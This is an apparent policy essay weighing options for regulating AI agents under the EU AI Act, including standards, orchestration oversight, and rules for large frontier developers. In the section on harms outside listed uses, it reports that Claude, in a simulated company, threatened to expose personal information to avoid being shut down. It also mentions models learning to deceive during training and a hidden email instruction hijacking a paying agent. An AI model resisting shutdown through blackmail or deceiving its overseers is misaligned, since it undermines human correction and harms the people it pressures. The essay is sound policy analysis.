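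The Commission could not use Article 7 to add a use to Annex III if the harm falls outside all of the annex's areas. Hacker and Holweg imagine a coding agent that writes, tests and installs security updates on laptops and tablets worldwide. One faulty update could disable a huge number of machines, yet the agent fits no use in Annex III and no product law in Annex I. Only Parliament and the Council can add an area. Nor could the Commission use Article 7 to list agents above a certain level of autonomy, as Nugteren suggests, because autonomy is a property of software, not a use within an area. Under Article 112, the Commission's first report on whether new areas are needed is due by August 2028.

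The best reply to this position is that an agent's risk can grow while its purpose stays the same. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that new risks often emerge when an agent gains new tools or permissions, which may have little to do with its intended purpose. If an employer lets the office agent pay invoices as well as read them, a hidden instruction in a supplier's email could cost the employer money, but the agent's legal class would not change.

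### Write standards and guidance for agents

The Future Society, the non-profit where Gardhouse and Oueslati work, would keep the Act and spell out how it applies to agents. The Act's requirements are broad enough to cover agents, but providers cannot easily tell what counts as compliance. Standards and guidance could clarify this without amending the law. Gardhouse and Oueslati's May 2026 article lists the questions they consider most pressing.

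| For harmonised standards on high-risk systems | For AI Office guidance on models with systemic risk |
|---|---|
| How can people oversee an autonomous agent? | How far must a model company assess foreseeable uses of its model in agents? |
| How should a provider manage personal data that an agent collects continuously in changing contexts? | Which safeguards against loss of control are sufficient for agents? |
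| What do accuracy, consistency and robustness mean for open-ended tasks? | How should model companies deal with risks that arise only when agents interact? |

The questions for the AI Office are more urgent because the duties they concern already apply. The standards could save small companies a lot of work. For example, a standard might specify how many rejected applications a recruiter has to read in each batch.

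One objection is that the standards are late and the current drafts omit several features of agents. The Commission can write its own specifications only if the standards process fails. A more basic objection is that standards affect how providers of high-risk systems comply, but not which systems are high-risk, so the tenant ranking and the coding agent would remain outside the rules. AI Office guidance could reach beyond the listed uses, but only for models with systemic risk, so neither the high-risk rules nor the guidance would cover a coding agent built on a smaller model.

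*Regulating AI Agents* partly accepts this. Besides better drafting, it recommends that regulators be able to continuously observe how agents behave in use, and that the AI Office pool the information companies already report. It also looks to contract law, liability law and financial regulation, which already govern many settings where agents work, but leaves the details to later research.

### Oversee the orchestration layer

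In their abstract, Hacker and Holweg call for a fundamental shift in oversight towards the orchestration layer, which assigns tasks to agents and controls what they remember, when they pause for a person's approval and what happens after an error. An agent that directs many others can spread a mistake much further than one that works alone.

Rules for models may not cover these risks. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations. A company could combine ten specialised models that each took 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations to train. None would reach the threshold, even though together they took 5 × 10<sup>23</sup>.

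Hacker and Holweg consider a new legal category of "GPAI agents" for agents that many companies build on. One of their examples is a "person evaluator" that customers could build into hiring, university admissions or medical triage. Its maker would assess the risks once, under duties similar to those of companies that make AI models, and its customers would not have to repeat the assessment.

They also give the case against the idea, which is that most of the risk comes from the underlying model, which the Act already covers, and that the new duties would fall on many small companies. The Cyber Resilience Act and liability law cover some of the remaining risk. They conclude that there is "no major urgency for regulatory reform", because agents that are largely independent of their models are still more theoretical than real. They want the Act's scheduled review to reconsider the question.

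Their proposals for the AI Act are therefore more modest than the abstract suggests:

- **A fixed oversight schedule.** For autonomous agents in high-risk uses, the rules would set minimum intervals between reviews, define what each review covers and require a record of the results.
- **Changes of purpose under product law.** A hospital that used a general agent for diagnosis would become the provider of a high-risk system, even though EU medical device law looks only at the manufacturer's stated purpose.
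- **Help from model companies.** Article 25(2) would require model companies to cooperate with a customer that has become the provider. According to Hacker and Holweg, negotiators removed these companies from the article.

Even a daily oversight review would come too late, because the office agent could send all 190 rejections within minutes. A review after every 20 rejections would work better. Under the third proposal, an employer that uses the Version C agent for ranking would get information about the model but would still know little about the agent company's own instructions and tests.

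Hacker and Holweg also propose changes to contract law. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable after its chatbot gave a customer misleading information about bereavement fares. Under Hacker and Holweg's "traffic light" system, an agent would show other people and software what it has authority to do. The office agent, for example, could show that it may arrange interviews but not offer jobs. Their proposals would also bar agents from some transactions, such as selling a company's core assets. These proposals come closest to regulating orchestration, because they limit what an agent may do whatever its task.

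Oversight at this level is difficult mainly because orchestration may have no single owner. Nugteren points out that when agents from several companies interact through a shared protocol, no company sees the whole system. Even within one company, the same orchestration software may plan a trip and rank applicants, so a regulator would still need to know the task to judge how much oversight it requires. Singapore's voluntary framework starts from an agent's tools and permissions but also takes into account how serious a mistake would be.

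### Regulate the companies behind the most capable models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes rules that apply to a company because of its size, such as a developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced AI. Ball later joined the White House's science policy office.

They argue that some of the most serious risks arise before anyone uses a model. During training, a model might learn to deceive people, and its users generally couldn't detect or correct this. It would make little sense to hold an employer responsible for an agent that tries to blackmail the employer. Rules for the whole AI company could also cover dangers unrelated to any particular model or use, such as sabotage by staff or the theft of a secret training method.

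Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, so the law regulates many banks as companies. It regulates medicines one by one because a maker's later actions rarely make a medicine more dangerous once it has left the factory.

They also think that thresholds based on a model's training soon become outdated. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That month OpenAI released o1-mini, which almost certainly fell below that line but outperformed many leading models in coding and mathematics. A developer's spending is easier to track and changes less quickly. A company might try to avoid the rules by splitting itself up, but banking law already has tests for whether companies are under common control.

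Leicht's *AI Is Not A Product* makes a political argument for the same approach. If campaigners spend their effort on product rules that prove unworkable, they will lack the support and ideas for better ones, and serious harms will go unregulated.

American lawmakers have partly adopted this approach. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, counts three states with laws on the most capable models. California's law applies its strictest rules to developers with at least $500 million in revenue, and New York adopted the same language in March 2026. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for a federal law, according to ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's blueprint appeared on 2 June 2026, in the same week as a bipartisan draft bill in the House of Representatives.

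The best reply is that none of this protects a job applicant from an unfair ranking. An agent company with a turnover of €60 million would be far below the spending threshold, and so would most employers. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave aside narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims, and accept that some rules on uses may be justified. They also admit that they have no "very good answer" for how to regulate smaller companies if dangerous capabilities spread to many of them. *Regulating AI Agents* raises the same concern about the laws in California and New York.

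The proposal would therefore work better as an addition to use-case rules than as a replacement. The EU already supplements its use-case rules with Chapter V of the AI Act, but that chapter applies to models because of their capability, not to companies because of their size.

### Cut the duties

Business groups fear that the Commission's draft guidelines would classify too many general-purpose systems as high-risk. Their best argument is that people often discover the most valuable uses of a general assistant after buying it. If a vendor has to prove that its assistant is safe for hiring, lending and education because it advertised help with "any office task", it will probably exclude those uses. A firm with ten employees would then have to buy a specialised product to sort job applications, or sort them by hand.

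Many companies could be affected. Hacker and Holweg cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 40% of business applications will include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025.

Ball and Ramakrishnan make a similar argument about HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered in early 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect access to jobs, loans and other services. They argue that even posting a vacancy on social media might have required an assessment, because an algorithm determines who sees it. They add that such paperwork moves decisions about AI to senior managers and discourages employees from experimenting to find good uses for it.

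Some of this criticism also applies to the AI Act, because Annex III lists systems that place targeted job advertisements. But the Act imposes lighter duties on private employers than the Texas bill would have, and even the broad reading does not cover assistants whose vendors consistently exclude high-risk uses.

Supporters of the duties can reply that cutting them shifts the burden to applicants, who cannot choose the software and would bear the effects of an untested ranking. Legislators have also already made concessions. The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties, and CERRE traces it to the debate about Europe's competitiveness.

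Article 6 provides a more precise remedy. It allows the Commission to add conditions to the filter if reliable evidence shows that some listed systems pose no significant risk. The Commission could use this power to exempt a general agent that only books interviews, since it is unclear whether the current filter does so. The duties for systems that rank applicants would remain.

### The proposals applied to two agents

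The five positions differ most clearly in how they would treat an agent on the Annex III list and one outside it.

| | Office agent sold for ranking applicants | Coding agent that updates laptops |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the rules as they are | High-risk duties from December 2027 | No high-risk duties unless legislators add an area |
| Write standards and guidance | The same duties, with tests designed for agents | Guidance for the model company, if its model poses systemic risk |
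| Hacker and Holweg's proposals | A fixed review schedule | No high-risk duties now; perhaps a new category later |
| Regulate the largest developers | Nothing specific to hiring | Duties for the developer if it is large enough |
| Cut the duties | Fewer duties, or none for a general assistant | No change |

Which position is most convincing depends on four disputed questions.

### Can a provider fix an agent's function in advance?

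Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that legislators can predict how people will use powerful AI. This is a good objection to a list that tries to cover every danger. It is weaker against Annex III, which mostly names decisions that people made long before AI, such as whom to hire or who gets a loan, so legislators did not have to predict what models would be able to do.

The evidence on whether providers can predict their agents' behaviour is mixed. Giving an agent a clear purpose does not by itself make its behaviour predictable. *Regulating AI Agents* describes Anthropic's vending-machine experiment, in which Claude had one clear function but at one point offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When someone told it that it was a computer program, it tried to contact Anthropic's security team.

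Restricting an agent's tools is more effective, because an agent without an email tool cannot email a rejection. The evidence therefore supports keeping use-case rules for agents whose makers have restricted their tools, and adding rules on tools and permissions for agents that customers can connect to anything.

The boundaries of the listed uses are sometimes unclear too. *Regulating AI Agents* asks whether an agent that trains a company's own staff counts as part of a vocational training institution. Guidance could answer questions like this without changing the list.

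### Who can reduce the risk most cheaply?

Whether to keep, supplement or replace use-case rules depends on where the fault lies. Suppose it costs €20,000 to test a model for bias with matched CVs. If 1,000 employers each tested the same model, they would spend €20 million, while the model company could test it once. This supports giving model companies more duties, such as helping customers that become providers, as Hacker and Holweg propose.

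But testing a model does not test the agent built on it. In *Boiling the Frog*, one model behaved very differently in two pieces of agent software. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that a model company cannot foresee every combination of tools and settings in which its model will work. The agent company is better placed to test those, and only the employer can ensure that a recruiter reads some of the rejected applications. This evidence counts against any proposal that relies on a single company, whether the model company or the employer.

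### How much serious harm falls outside the listed uses?

Many of the best-known incidents with agents fell outside the uses listed in Annex III. They include the theft of a user's login details, the published attack on a volunteer programmer and the break-in at Hugging Face.

Anthropic also placed Claude in a simulated company with access to internal emails and told it to promote American industrial competitiveness. When Claude read that managers planned to shut it down, it threatened to reveal unrelated personal information unless they cancelled the plan. Reading office email is not a high-risk use. The experiment shows that a model can do this, but a simulation can't show how often it would happen in a real office. Together, these cases support separate rules for capable models, whatever people use them for.

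However, publicised incidents are a poor guide to total harm. *Regulating AI Agents* cites research in which language models that screened CVs disadvantaged applicants by gender and race. Rejected applicants rarely learn this, so such cases seldom reach the news. The list could therefore cover a larger share of the harm than the incidents suggest.

Official reports will not settle the question either, because the AI Act does not require the maker of a coding agent built on a smaller model to report serious incidents. They are therefore likely to understate the harm from uses outside the high-risk list.

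### Can authorities check what vendors declare?

An inspector could compare an agent company's sales page, terms and instructions in an afternoon, but testing whether the agent's ranking is accurate requires specialists, data and computing power, which authorities lack.

Company size is one of the easiest things to check. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that only five to ten American firms develop frontier AI. But spending figures show only which companies the rules cover, and an authority would still have to judge whether those companies' safety work is adequate. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* finds that no existing law or proposal requires this work to be adequate, and that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years.

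By mid-2026, 24 companies had signed the EU's GPAI Code of Practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta had refused, according to *Regulating AI Agents*. Signatories largely choose their own safeguards and have to justify them. This makes it harder to defend relying on companies' declarations, and is a reason to give authorities more staff and better access to information about agents in use.

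Rules can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if the duties depended on a model's dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to investigate those properties. The agent company in Version C has a similar incentive, because if it learns that recruiters regularly ask its agent for rankings, an authority may doubt that its exclusion of hiring is sincere. A duty to check a sample of customers' requests would remove the advantage of not knowing, but it would also require the company to read some of its customers' confidential work.
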